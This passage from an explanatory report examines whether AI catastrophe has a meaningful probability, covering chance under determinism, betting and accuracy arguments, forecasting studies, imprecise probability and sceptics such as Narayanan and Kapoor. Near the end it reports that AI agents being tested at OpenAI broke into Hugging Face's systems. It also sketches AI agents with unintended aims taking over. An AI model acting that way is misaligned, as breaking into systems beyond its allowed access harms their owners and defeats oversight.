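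The example also shows that the proportions have to come from the physics, not from an assumption that equal widths are equally likely. Gallow mentions that when Diaconis and colleagues included a tossed coin's wobble in their analysis, they found that the coin has about a 51% probability of landing with the same side up as when it started.

Gallow thinks Myrvold's account still lets too much evidence affect the chances. Suppose you have good evidence that the wheel will land on black. You may then reasonably concentrate your density on the black pockets, but your evidence hasn't changed the wheel or the chance of black. Gallow therefore starts from the credences that would be reasonable with no evidence about the spin, and combines them with the correct account of how the wheel moves. He needs to assume only that, without evidence, nobody should draw sharp distinctions between very similar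 starting speeds. This assumption rules out the third gambler's density without requiring everyone to treat all speeds as equally likely.

Gallow uses this definition to derive his own version of the Principal Principle, which differs from Lewis's in what evidence it treats as admissible. Lewis would normally admit evidence that the wheel started at between 4.15 and 4.16 metres per second, because it is about the past. Gallow excludes it because it helps to predict the colour. His chances are compatible with determinism largely because he excludes the evidence that would let someone predict the outcome.

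Gallow's account has the odd consequence that one event can have two chances. He describes a slot machine that calculates each number from the one before, so the first number determines every later result. About one in 1,000 of the possible first numbers leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The casino picked six first numbers at random, exactly one of which leads to a payout on that pull, and rolled a die to choose between them. The chance of a payout is 1/1,000 measured over the possible first numbers, but 1/6 measured over the ways the die could roll. Gallow accepts both chances, but says that someone who knows all of this should have a credence of 1/6. If 6,000 machines fitted this description, she should expect about 1,000 of them to pay out. This is a new form of the reference class problem, because even someone who knows that an event has a chance of 1/1,000 may need to ask whether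 another chance reflects more of what she knows.

Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, thinks the arbitrary functions are of little philosophical use. Gallow describes this rival approach as replacing people's credences with the frequencies at which starting conditions occur, or would occur in a long series of trials. That works better for roulette wheels, which croupiers spin thousands of times, than for a technology that nobody has yet built.

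In *Chance and Determinism*, Emery uses "chance" only for probabilities that depend entirely on the world and not on anyone's evidence or reasoning. Myrvold's and Gallow's probabilities do not meet that standard because both depend on what it is reasonable to believe. Emery wants something stronger because probabilities seem to explain physical events. For example, gas released in one half of a box spreads out because it is extremely unlikely to do anything else, and nobody's beliefs make it spread. Someone who agrees with Schaffer can reply that the exact starting positions of the particles, together with the laws, already explain what the gas does.

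Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe can leave this dispute partly open. The width of the pockets is a physical fact, and it leads people with very different beliefs to the same 50% for red, whether or not that 50% is a real chance.

### Chances at a higher level

List and Pivato argue, without relying on anyone's credences, that whether an event has a chance between 0 and 1 depends on the level at which one describes the world. A physicist might describe a coin by the position and speed of every molecule, while a gambler says only whether it landed heads or tails. Many microscopic states correspond to the same state at the gambler's level, so two worlds can have the same history at that level but different futures, even though the microscopic laws allow only one future for each.

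They illustrate this with a number between 0 and 1 that changes by a fixed rule. If the number is at most 1/2, the next number is twice as large. If it is larger than 1/2, the next number is twice its distance from 1. Starting at 1/7, the sequence runs 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on. An observer who records only A when the number is at most 1/2 and B when it is larger gets A, A, B, B, A. Every possible sequence of As and Bs comes from some starting number, so no record of past letters, however long, determines the next one. Small differences also grow quickly, so two starting numbers that differ by one part in a billion will typically be far apart after about 30 steps.

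At the level of letters, A and B can each consistently have a chance of 1/2 at every step, and List and Pivato argue that these chances meet all six requirements. They think critics who say the exact number makes the next letter certain are mixing two levels of description.

They also test whether a probability reflects only ignorance by asking whether complete information about the past at the chosen level would turn it into 0 or 1. For example, the police can treat tomorrow's pickpocketing at a railway station as a matter of chance, but a probability of 1/3 that Jones committed a past murder reflects only what the investigation has found so far.

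The argument shows that chances between 0 and 1 can exist at a higher level, but not how large they are. List and Pivato acknowledge that many other sets of chances would fit their sequence of letters, and they choose 1/2 because it treats A and B alike. A forecaster who describes the coming century in terms of governments, companies and accidents could therefore say that a catastrophe has a chance at that level, but she would need laws or records at the same level to find out what that chance is.

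### Which catastrophes resemble the wheel

These philosophers discuss wheels, coins and gases. The application to catastrophes below is this report's own extension of their arguments.

An accident that depends on small differences in timing can closely resemble the wheel. Suppose a laboratory's containment system restarts for six minutes in every hour, and a power cut during a restart would release a dangerous virus. One engineer expects the next power cut to come in a winter storm, and another in a summer heatwave. If each engineer's probability density for the time of the cut has a single peak no higher than 1% per hour, both must put the probability of a cut during a restart between 9.8% and 10.2%, by the same reasoning as for the wheel. They can agree on this without any record of past releases.

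But they may still disagree about the total risk. If one engineer thinks there is a 50% probability of a power cut this year and the other thinks 5%, and both rule out more than one power cut, their estimates of a release are about 5% and 0.5%. The argument fails if the power cuts and restarts are connected. If each restart draws enough current to overload the supply, most power cuts may happen during restarts, which would make 10% far too low. The third gambler's density, which looked absurd for a roulette wheel, would then be the right one. So the engineers need to check for common causes before they rely on the 10%.

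A collider disaster is different if the main doubt is about the laws of nature. Suppose, to simplify, that the laws either rule out a disaster or make one almost certain over the machine's lifetime. A physicist whose credence in the dangerous laws is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure) should have about the same credence in a disaster. But nothing in the world corresponds to that figure the way the pockets correspond to 50%. If 1,000 planets like Earth each built the same collider, either none or nearly all of them would be destroyed. Small differences in how the particles collide don't make people's beliefs converge, because they don't affect which laws are true. Quantum mechanics may give each collision a real chance of starting a disaster, just as it gives a radium atom a chance of decaying, but the physicist is uncertain about how large that chance is.

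Advanced AI seems more like the collider than the laboratory, because the outcome may depend on a few large facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether ordinary training methods tend to produce systems with aims that people can live with, and whether people would notice in time if those methods did not. This makes agreement harder, as the wheel illustrates. If its bands were 20 turns wide, it would stop on red after anything up to 20 turns and on black after 20 to 40. The gamblers' beliefs about the spin would be the same as before, but the one who expects 10 to 20 turns would now be certain of red, while the one who expects about 30 would give red a probability of only about 1%.

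A defender of chance could reply that a century is long enough for tiny differences to grow, as they do in List and Pivato's sequence. Who gets a job at an AI company, or which bug an engineer notices, might decide whether a catastrophe happens. This is plausible, and it may mean that an AI catastrophe has a chance in List and Pivato's sense. But the size of that chance would still depend on large facts, such as whether training reliably produces safe systems. Many more of these small events could lead to disaster if training usually produced dangerous systems than if it reliably produced safe ones. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true has to average over the two cases, as in Lewis's coin example.

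Learning one fact about how training works could therefore change her estimate a great deal. But someone trying to predict the colour on a ten-turn spin gains almost nothing from measuring the starting speed to within 1%, because the result could still be any of about 14 pockets.

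## The case for probabilities as degrees of belief

A forecaster can say that a catastrophe has a 10% probability without believing that objective chances exist. Many philosophers and forecasters think the figure is her credence, or degree of belief. It is meaningful even for an event that can happen only once, because it guides what she does.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, measured a person's degree of belief by the actions and bets she is willing to take. In a simple version, her credence in a catastrophe is 10% if she thinks 10 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens. She would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

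Many decisions are like bets. Suppose the director of a laboratory can spend £5 million on a second containment system, which would certainly prevent an accident costing £100 million. If only money matters, she should buy the system if her credence in the accident is above 5%. No such accident has happened, so she has no frequency to look up, but she still has to decide. If she refuses to name a probability and doesn't buy the system, she has done what someone with a credence below 5% would do.

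### The betting argument

Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that a catastrophe will happen this century and 80% that it won't. For 10 pence, she would sell a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, and for 80 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A buyer who takes both pays her 90 pence. One of the tickets must win, so she pays out £1 and loses 10 pence whatever happens.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her credences add up to more than 100%, the buyer can sell her the tickets instead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false, so she pays $1.02 for two tickets that together pay $1. Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that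 if someone's credences follow the rules, no finite set of bets priced according to them guarantees her a loss. For example, someone with credences of 10% and 90% would sell both tickets for a total of £1 and pay out £1.

One objection is that she can refuse to bet. Another is that the buyer could instead have sold her both tickets for 90 pence, which would have given her a certain profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hájek with the reply to this second objection that people should accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair. Someone with consistent credences can then make a certain profit too, if a seller offers her both tickets for less than their guaranteed payout. But only someone with inconsistent credences can accept a set of such bets and be certain to lose.

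The first objection matters less if the bets only reveal a mistake that she has already made. The two tickets together are worth exactly £1, because one of them must win, yet she values them at 90 pence in total when she considers them one at a time, so she has put two different prices on the same thing. This reading also works for bets on extinction, where nobody could collect the winnings.

However, the rules can be too demanding. The conjecture P ≠ NP, on which Kinney's argument relied, is unproved. If it is true, strict versions of the rules require a credence of 100% in it, because it is a mathematical truth. A specialist who is 95% sure of it would then sell a £1 ticket on it for 95 pence and be bound to lose money, although 95% seems more reasonable than complete certainty.

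### The accuracy argument

Another argument for consistency is based on accuracy rather than money. The philosopher James Joyce treats credences as forecasts, which are better the closer they are to the truth. He argues that nobody should keep a set of credences if some other set is certain to be more accurate. The table uses the Brier score and adds the penalties for "a catastrophe will happen" and "no catastrophe will happen".

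| Credence in catastrophe | Credence in no catastrophe | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| 15% | 85% | 1.445 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.96 | 0.0002 |

The woman who sold the tickets is in the first row. If she changed her credences to 15% and 85%, her penalty would be lower whether or not the catastrophe happened, so she can already know that her present credences are worse. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every inconsistent set of credences has a consistent alternative that scores better in every possible case, and no consistent set has such an alternative.

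This doesn't mean that 15% is the right credence. If she had thought carefully about the 10% but very little about the 80%, she should probably move to 10% and 90%, even though this would raise her penalty if the catastrophe happened.

The theorem can't help anyone choose between 10% and 1% either. The third row has the lower penalty if a catastrophe happens, and the fourth if it doesn't. Predd and colleagues' result implies that, for any two different consistent forecasts, each does better than the other in at least one case. The betting argument has the same limit, since someone with credences of 1% and 99% also sells her two tickets for exactly £1. Both tests therefore allow extreme beliefs, such as being 99% sure that the world will end on Tuesday, as long as the person is 1% sure that it won't.

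Joyce's argument also assumes that inaccuracy is the only thing that can be wrong with a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) considers a critic who thinks that credences should also match the evidence. This critic would have a reason to reject the more accurate credences if they matched the evidence less closely. Defenders answer that the rules of evidence follow from accuracy. They have given accuracy arguments for updating by Bayes' rule and for Lewis's Principal Principle, among others. Christopher Meacham objects that these arguments rely on different rules for choosing between options, and that those rules may be incompatible.

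Consistency is still worth having because it rules out errors such as giving AI a higher probability of killing everyone by 2050 than of killing a billion people by then. But the two people in the earlier example, who started at 1 in 6 and 1 in 1,000, were consistent throughout. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic of discovery. Someone can accept both arguments and still think that no particular probability of a catastrophe is justified.

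### Why not use words?

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who object to numerical probabilities already make the same judgements in words. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. The same phrase would describe a landing by then on Pluto or in the Andromeda galaxy, though reaching Andromeda would require new physics. The team could invent and explain more phrases to mark the difference, but Alexander thinks it is simpler to say "5%", especially when some space agencies would act differently at 5% than at 25%.

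Vague words can also hide a disagreement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

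A common objection is that a figure such as 30% is falsely precise. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the middle of a wider category, as though the forecaster had used a phrase instead. With three equal categories, for low, medium and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate.

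The researchers then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding, question by question. The table gives the average increase in the penalty.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

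A few questions account for much of the loss among superforecasters, the top 2% of performers. On the median question, their penalty rose by 10.2% with seven equal categories and by 141.7% with two. The percentages are also large because their penalties were so small before rounding. For example, if rounding changes a superforecaster's probability from 2% to about 7% and the event doesn't happen, her penalty becomes about 13 times as large but rises by less than 0.005.

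Rounding to the official phrases made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Unlike "a fair chance", these phrases have fixed definitions ("even chance" means 45 to 55%). So the study gives much stronger support for using numbers instead of two or three broad categories than for using them instead of seven well-defined phrases. It also compared numbers only with rounded numbers, not with what people would have written if asked for words.

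The results for rare events, which matter most here, are mixed. When superforecasters gave a probability of 14% or less, rounding to seven equal categories increased their penalty by 86% on average and 32% on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, rounding increased the average penalty by only 3.4% and slightly improved the score on the median question. Under the logarithmic rule, it improved both the average and median scores. Discussing an earlier draft in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman said that forecasters generally gained most from precision when probabilities were very small. The published figures support this only for superforecasters.

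The study can't show whether anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, because both fall at the bottom of the lowest category. Alexander likes percentages because they give a speaker about 100 options, but the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11 categories, which is still more than the official list provides. An hour's training in probability helped people divide the scale more finely, while education and skill with numbers made little difference.

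Readers can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence it is based on. Alexander gives the example of two coins, one known to be fair and the other biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% for both. He thinks this is harmless because anyone can ask how much evidence supports a figure. It is harmless only if people do ask, since two forecasters who both say 10% for the coming decade may have good reason to give very different figures for the century. Some philosophers would show the amount of evidence in the credence itself by using a range instead of a single number.

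### Is any event really unique?

Some people accept probabilities for coin tosses but not for unique events, such as Greece leaving the eurozone or Iran complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement, two examples from *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Governments base policies on beliefs about such events. Mellers and colleagues note that one answer to the sceptics is that every event is unique in some way, and whether we treat it as unique depends on how we define the reference class.

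Even a coin toss is unique if the description includes the date, the coin and the hand that tosses it, but people still treat it as one of many coin tosses. Likewise, Greece had never left the eurozone, but countries had left other currency unions. An AI catastrophe would be the first of its kind, but it would also be a case of a new technology causing harm, or of one species displacing another.

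This is a good answer to the claim that unique events can't have probabilities, because that claim would also rule out probabilities for coin tosses. But the forecaster still faces the reference class problem.

Alexander offers a more practical reason to think some numbers for one-off events are better than others. Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, might put the probability that a president will be impeached at 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters tend to arrive at similar figures. An oil trader who used their number would do better in the long run than one who picked a number at random. If critics refuse to call it a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability", as long as they use it in the same way.

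He then asks readers to treat his own 20% probability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100 in the same way, but this is less convincing. People trust Samotsvety's 17% because of the group's track record on other forecasts, and nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction. The impeachment example shows that some probabilities for a unique event are better than others, but not that anyone has found a good one for AI.

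### Equal ignorance, different numbers

Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a probability of 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* responds to each of his arguments without defending frequentism, and criticizes his use of 50% in particular.

The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, an old rule for giving equal credence to possibilities when you have no reason to favour one over another. But the answer depends on how you list the possibilities.

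- The first lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and gives catastrophe 1/2.
- The second lists "catastrophe by accident", "catastrophe through deliberate misuse" and "no catastrophe", and gives catastrophe 2/3.
- The third lists "catastrophe", "AI becomes powerful but stays safe" and "AI never becomes powerful", and gives catastrophe 1/3.

They are equally ignorant and all consistent, so neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument counts against any of them. Both arguments do count against one person using two of the lists at once. If she gave catastrophe a probability of 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on another, she would buy a ticket that pays £1 in a catastrophe for 50 pence and sell it back for 33. But neither argument gives her a reason to choose one list over another. Some philosophers have given accuracy arguments for the principle of indifference, but these also have to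 start from a list of possibilities.

One could object that naming two causes of a catastrophe shouldn't make it more likely, so the second person should split the first person's 1/2 into 1/4 for each cause. That is sensible if the first person's list was the right starting point. A die's six equal faces are a good reason to list six possibilities, but the future of AI has no similar feature that tells us which possibilities to list.

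Alexander's best reply is that nobody is actually this ignorant. People find 50% absurd because they know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, which suggests a low figure. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so they can't treat it as a typical technology. A credence should reflect all of this evidence, and people who have it don't need to give equal credence to every possibility on a list.

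Evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the three people get evidence that is 20 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. By Bayes' rule, their credences fall from 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3 to about 4.8%, 9.1% and 2.4%. All three now think a catastrophe is unlikely, but the highest credence is nearly four times the lowest.

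## The case that no justified number exists

Three people can reason consistently from the same evidence about AI and still reach credences of 2.4%, 4.8% and 9.1%. A sceptic would say that the evidence justifies none of these figures. Economists made this kind of objection about business and war a century ago.

### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what proportion will, so he can count the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such proportion, because no large group of past decisions is similar enough to this one. Someone estimating the probability of a technological catastrophe also lacks a large group of similar past cases.

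In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), J. M. Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that this relation often has no numerical value. In his example, someone sets out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that, on this evidence, rain might be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. In a 1937 article he wrote that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of a given copper price in twenty years' time.

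A follower of Ramsey can reply that the walker still has to take an umbrella or leave it, and that her choice shows roughly how likely she thinks rain is. Keynes accepted that people have to act as though they had calculated the odds, and Knight accepted that business people act on estimates. They denied only that evidence supports these estimates as a record of burst bottles would. The betting argument doesn't refute this, because it shows only what someone's credence is, and her evidence may permit other credences.

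### Updating a range

Philosophers have developed Keynes's idea into the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of credences instead of one. For example, someone might think the evidence about AI permits any credence in a catastrophe from 0.1% to 20%, and decline to pick a single number. Ranges distinguish Alexander's two coins, since the fair coin gets exactly 50% and the coin with an unknown bias gets a wide range. They could also make public estimates clearer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), when people inside an AI laboratory say 10%, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

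To update a range, one applies Bayes' rule to every credence in it. The table shows what happens to the two ends.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | 0.1% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 250 | 20% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.96% |

In every row, the odds at the top of the range are about 250 times the odds at the bottom. Evidence moves the whole range up or down, but it narrows the range in percentage points only by pushing both ends towards 0% or both towards 100%. A moderate warning, with a likelihood ratio of 3, makes the range twice as wide.

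Raising the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 20%, the original top, takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250, because the odds must rise from 1:999 to 1:4. That evidence would have to be very surprising to someone who started at 0.1%. Her credence would rise by a factor of 200, which is consistent only if she had given the evidence a probability of 1 in 200 or less.

The range can widen further if the people whose credences it covers interpret the evidence differently. If the person with the lowest credence takes an accident as reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the person with the highest takes it as a warning, with a ratio of 3, the range widens to 0.03% to 43%.

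Complete ignorance is worse still, because someone who starts with every credence between 0 and 1 will have the same range after any evidence short of proof. For every credence she might end with, some starting credence leads to it. To learn anything, she must rule out some credences in advance, and she needs a reason for where she draws the line. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post, criticizes Ord for giving a range of 10 to 50% for the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis without justifying it. The post adds that a stated range also implies precision, because it excludes 9% and 51%. It favors words instead, but these can mislead too, as "a fair chance" misled Kennedy.

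Opponents of ranges would average the possible figures instead, as Ord does, giving more weight to those that seem more likely to be right. Sceptics reply that these weights are themselves credences, and that if the evidence doesn't settle the probability of a catastrophe, it may not settle the weights either. Calculation can't resolve this disagreement. But a range of 0.1% to 20% is still informative, because it rules out both 1 in a million and 50%.

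### No reference class and no theory

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* said that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor gave detailed reasons for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and find only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement.

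Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever uniquely correct and that AI differs from other cases in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough to set a price. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or whether they would lose control of it.

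A good enough theory can justify a probability without past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and can then put the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. Astronomers can similarly estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because the system is purely physical. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as many computations as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

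The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the highest quarter of AI experts' estimates of AI extinction risk were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of superforecasters' estimates. Past success doesn't make a forecaster credible on every question. If she had predicted elections well, that wouldn't be enough reason to believe her when she announced that aliens were about to land. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that people could hardly detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks from an ordinary track record. Even a forecaster with a good model should allow for the possibility that it is wrong, and she can't use the model to work out how likely that is.

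They conclude only that today's figures cannot justify public policy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that even the best available estimate may not meet this standard. They do not object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, and they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They also say that their case is empirical and that better justification might appear one day.

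*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends forecasting without clear reference classes. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that changes in an estimate are informative. Metaculus users put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This record is useful, but it does little to answer an objection about events without precedent, because countries have often invaded their neighbours.

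Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's figures are inconsistent, because seeing an event they gave a 1% chance can multiply their estimate by at most 100, to 1 in 10,000. With that correction the example works, and the person who found the attack more surprising still raises their estimate by a larger factor.

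Others have tried to explain their judgements step by step. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, uses a taxonomy to produce rough estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who thinks the risk is low, multiplied five judgements:

- 95% that people will build AI with general abilities;
- 65% that they will build powerful agents before it becomes easy to make them safe;
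- 20% that they will fail to give such agents acceptable aims;
- 50% that the agents could take over;
- 15% that no well-behaved AI would stop them.

The product of the five inputs is just under 1%. The reader then lowered this to perhaps 1 in 10,000, because the conclusion resembled the beliefs of doomsday cults and specific long-range predictions usually fail. The reasoning is now explicit enough for critics to dispute each step. But all five inputs are still guesses, and the last adjustment, which changed the answer almost a hundredfold, didn't come from the chain.

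Several readers noted that if nobody can justify a high figure, nobody can justify a negligible one either. One asked what people should do if they learned, reliably but without any detail, that aliens would arrive in twenty years. They would have no reference class or theory to work from, but they would still have good reason to worry.

Narayanan and Kapoor refined their position in 2025, in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% probability of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor say a 10% probability of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to resolve it. If determinism is true, the two cases differ only in what research can find out. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues aims that people didn't intend,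 in the same group as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their original essay on the *AI as Normal Technology* site with a new preface. In the preface, they say that estimates of AI extinction risk have become no more rigorous, though they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel. In a follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept calculations of expected harm for biological risks but not for extinction from AI. They cite a 2019 warning that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. Past pandemics support a warning of that size. But an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity would be as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe, so their objection should also apply to some biological estimates.

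Some critics of these sceptics argue about AI rather than probability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Other sceptics point to how widely forecasts vary. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, a judgement that requires some evidence about the risk. Disagreement alone can't show that every forecast is baseless, since some forecasters may have reasoned badly.

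### Rival models that fit the same evidence

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could not derive a single justified probability from today's evidence.

The author calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and would lead people to similar estimates, whatever they first believed. For AI, the author contrasts two frameworks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI is likely to kill everyone, mocked this with a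 parable about an approaching asteroid that promises immortality. The author uses both as illustrations and doesn't claim to represent either man's full views.

Both frameworks fit the history of AI so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and their supporters' credences stay roughly where they began. Even if each year brought evidence for catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, moving a credence from 0.1% to 20% would take about 555 years.

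Preferring the simpler framework doesn't settle the choice, even for an ideal reasoner, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe each theory. A standard way to apply this preference is to write each theory as a computer program and halve its prior probability for every extra bit of length. A programming language with a short expression for "deceptive AI" favours one theory, and a language with a short expression for "stable institutions" favours the other. Because a program can translate between the languages, the difference has a limit, so the author doesn't claim that any figure is as good as any other. But the limit may not help much. An advantage of 8 bits, the space a computer typically uses to store one letter, multiplies the odds in favour of a theory by about 250. If that theory makes a catastrophe nearly certain and the other nearly rules it out, this is enough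 to raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 20%.

New evidence can even push people's estimates further apart. The author imagines an AI system that finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the scare will lead governments to regulate it in time. In a real case from the 2026 debate, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that alarmed reports of such behaviour were soon followed by "debunkings" that blamed poor programming and bad security.

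Agreement takes much longer if some evidence widens the gap. Suppose two people are 8 bits apart and each new piece of evidence changes the gap by a tenth of a bit. If every piece narrows it, they agree after 80 pieces. If 45% of the pieces widen it, they need about 800 on average. If more than half widen it, they will probably never agree.

These results are all conditional. The appendix proves that if the evidence fits high-risk and low-risk models about equally well, and two frameworks give those models opposite weights, then the frameworks' overall probabilities stay far apart. But the proof assumes the first condition, and nobody has shown that evidence about AI meets it.

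A long enough record of safe AI would shift the priors, although the author says that even a thousand years would leave them in place. A model that gives catastrophe an independent 20% chance in each century gives ten safe centuries a probability of only 11%, while a model that gives it a 0.1% chance gives them 99%. Surviving that long would therefore favour the safer model by a factor of about 9, if one ignores the fact that only survivors could make the observation. The author's claim is much more plausible for the few years of evidence available now.

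### Can anyone observe a permanent loss?

In its second argument, the LessWrong essay gives a mathematical reason why a definition of the event, such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential", is hard to apply. Benthall (2026) makes the same complaint informally in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, where he asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad to extinction.

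No finite stretch of history can prove whether humanity will ever suffer a permanent loss, meaning one from which it never recovers. After a thousand years of ruin, recovery could still come in the next century, and after a recovery, a final collapse could still follow. A finite record can settle some other questions about the future, such as whether a computer program will ever stop, if the program stops after an hour.

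The author thinks this matters because a reasoner who estimates the probability by simulating many futures has to stop each simulation at some point and label it, and any rule for doing so will mislabel some futures. The author also argues that making the rule more accurate requires extra information that no computation can supply, so people must build in their own assumptions.

It is easy to prove that every such rule makes some mistakes if one assumes that a permanent loss depends only on the endless remainder of history, not on any finite beginning. The author states this assumption explicitly, along with a more technical one about how hard the event is to compute. The further claim that the best rules of limited length in two frameworks must differ is a conjecture.

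Even if we grant the assumptions, a rule that makes mistakes may be good enough. If it mislabels futures with a total probability of one in a million, it changes an estimate of 10% by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A rule that counts the death of every human as permanent would rarely be wrong. An event can also have an exact probability without a finite test. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of infinitely many heads is 1, although no finite record of tosses could confirm that outcome. The author replies that the future is too complex for such a neat formula. That may be true, but then the obstacle is complexity rather than permanence.

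The argument is strongest when catastrophe is defined vaguely, for example as a lasting loss of potential, because two people may then be estimating the probabilities of different events. It has little force against a definition like "AI kills at least 90% of people by 2100", because a finite record would show whether that had happened.

### Would everyday evidence be enough?

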